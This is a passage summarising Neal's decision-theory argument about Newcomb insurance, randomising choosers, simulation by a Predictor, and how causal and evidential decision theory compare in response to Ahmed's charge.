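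Neal imagines a chooser who has a display showing her current choice, a button that changes it, and a hidden timer that eventually makes it final. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice depends on exactly when she presses it, which an uncomfortable chair or a thought about dinner could affect. A Predictor who uses categories could not foresee this timing and would be right about her only half the time, but the problem requires the Predictor's accuracy, R, to be above 0.75. Forbidding her to randomise would not help, because her reasoning has the same effect as a coin toss even though she never decided to randomise.

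If the Predictor simulates the player, she may be the copy, and Neal concludes that both theories recommend taking one box and betting "right". She gets $125 if the real player and the copy both follow this plan. If she instead took both boxes and bet "wrong", the real player would get $175 if she is the real player, but lose $75 if she is the copy. If she thinks these possibilities are equally likely, switching has an expected value of only $50, so she has no reason to think she could have done better.

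Neal's argument therefore answers the charge for people who compare whole plans. For them, the story is contradictory without simulation, and with simulation CDT gives the same advice as EDT. But Ahmed's charge also applies to a follower of CDT who takes her later bet into account when she makes her first choice. If she initially thinks the Predictor forecast one-boxing, she leans towards taking one box, which makes her more confident about the forecast. Her choice is stable, and a Predictor might be able to learn which kinds of people start with that belief. Neal doubts that the belief should or would survive careful thought, but does not pursue the point. If it can, Ahmed's charge still stands against this follower of CDT, and causal theorists have to rely on the reply about control.

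Neal also wonders whether a similar argument would show that nobody could set up Adversarial Offer. That would be harder to show, because Newcomb insurance, with Ahmed's figures, needs a Predictor who is right more than three-quarters of the time, whereas the seller in Adversarial Offer can profit by being right slightly more than half the time about which box her customer buys.
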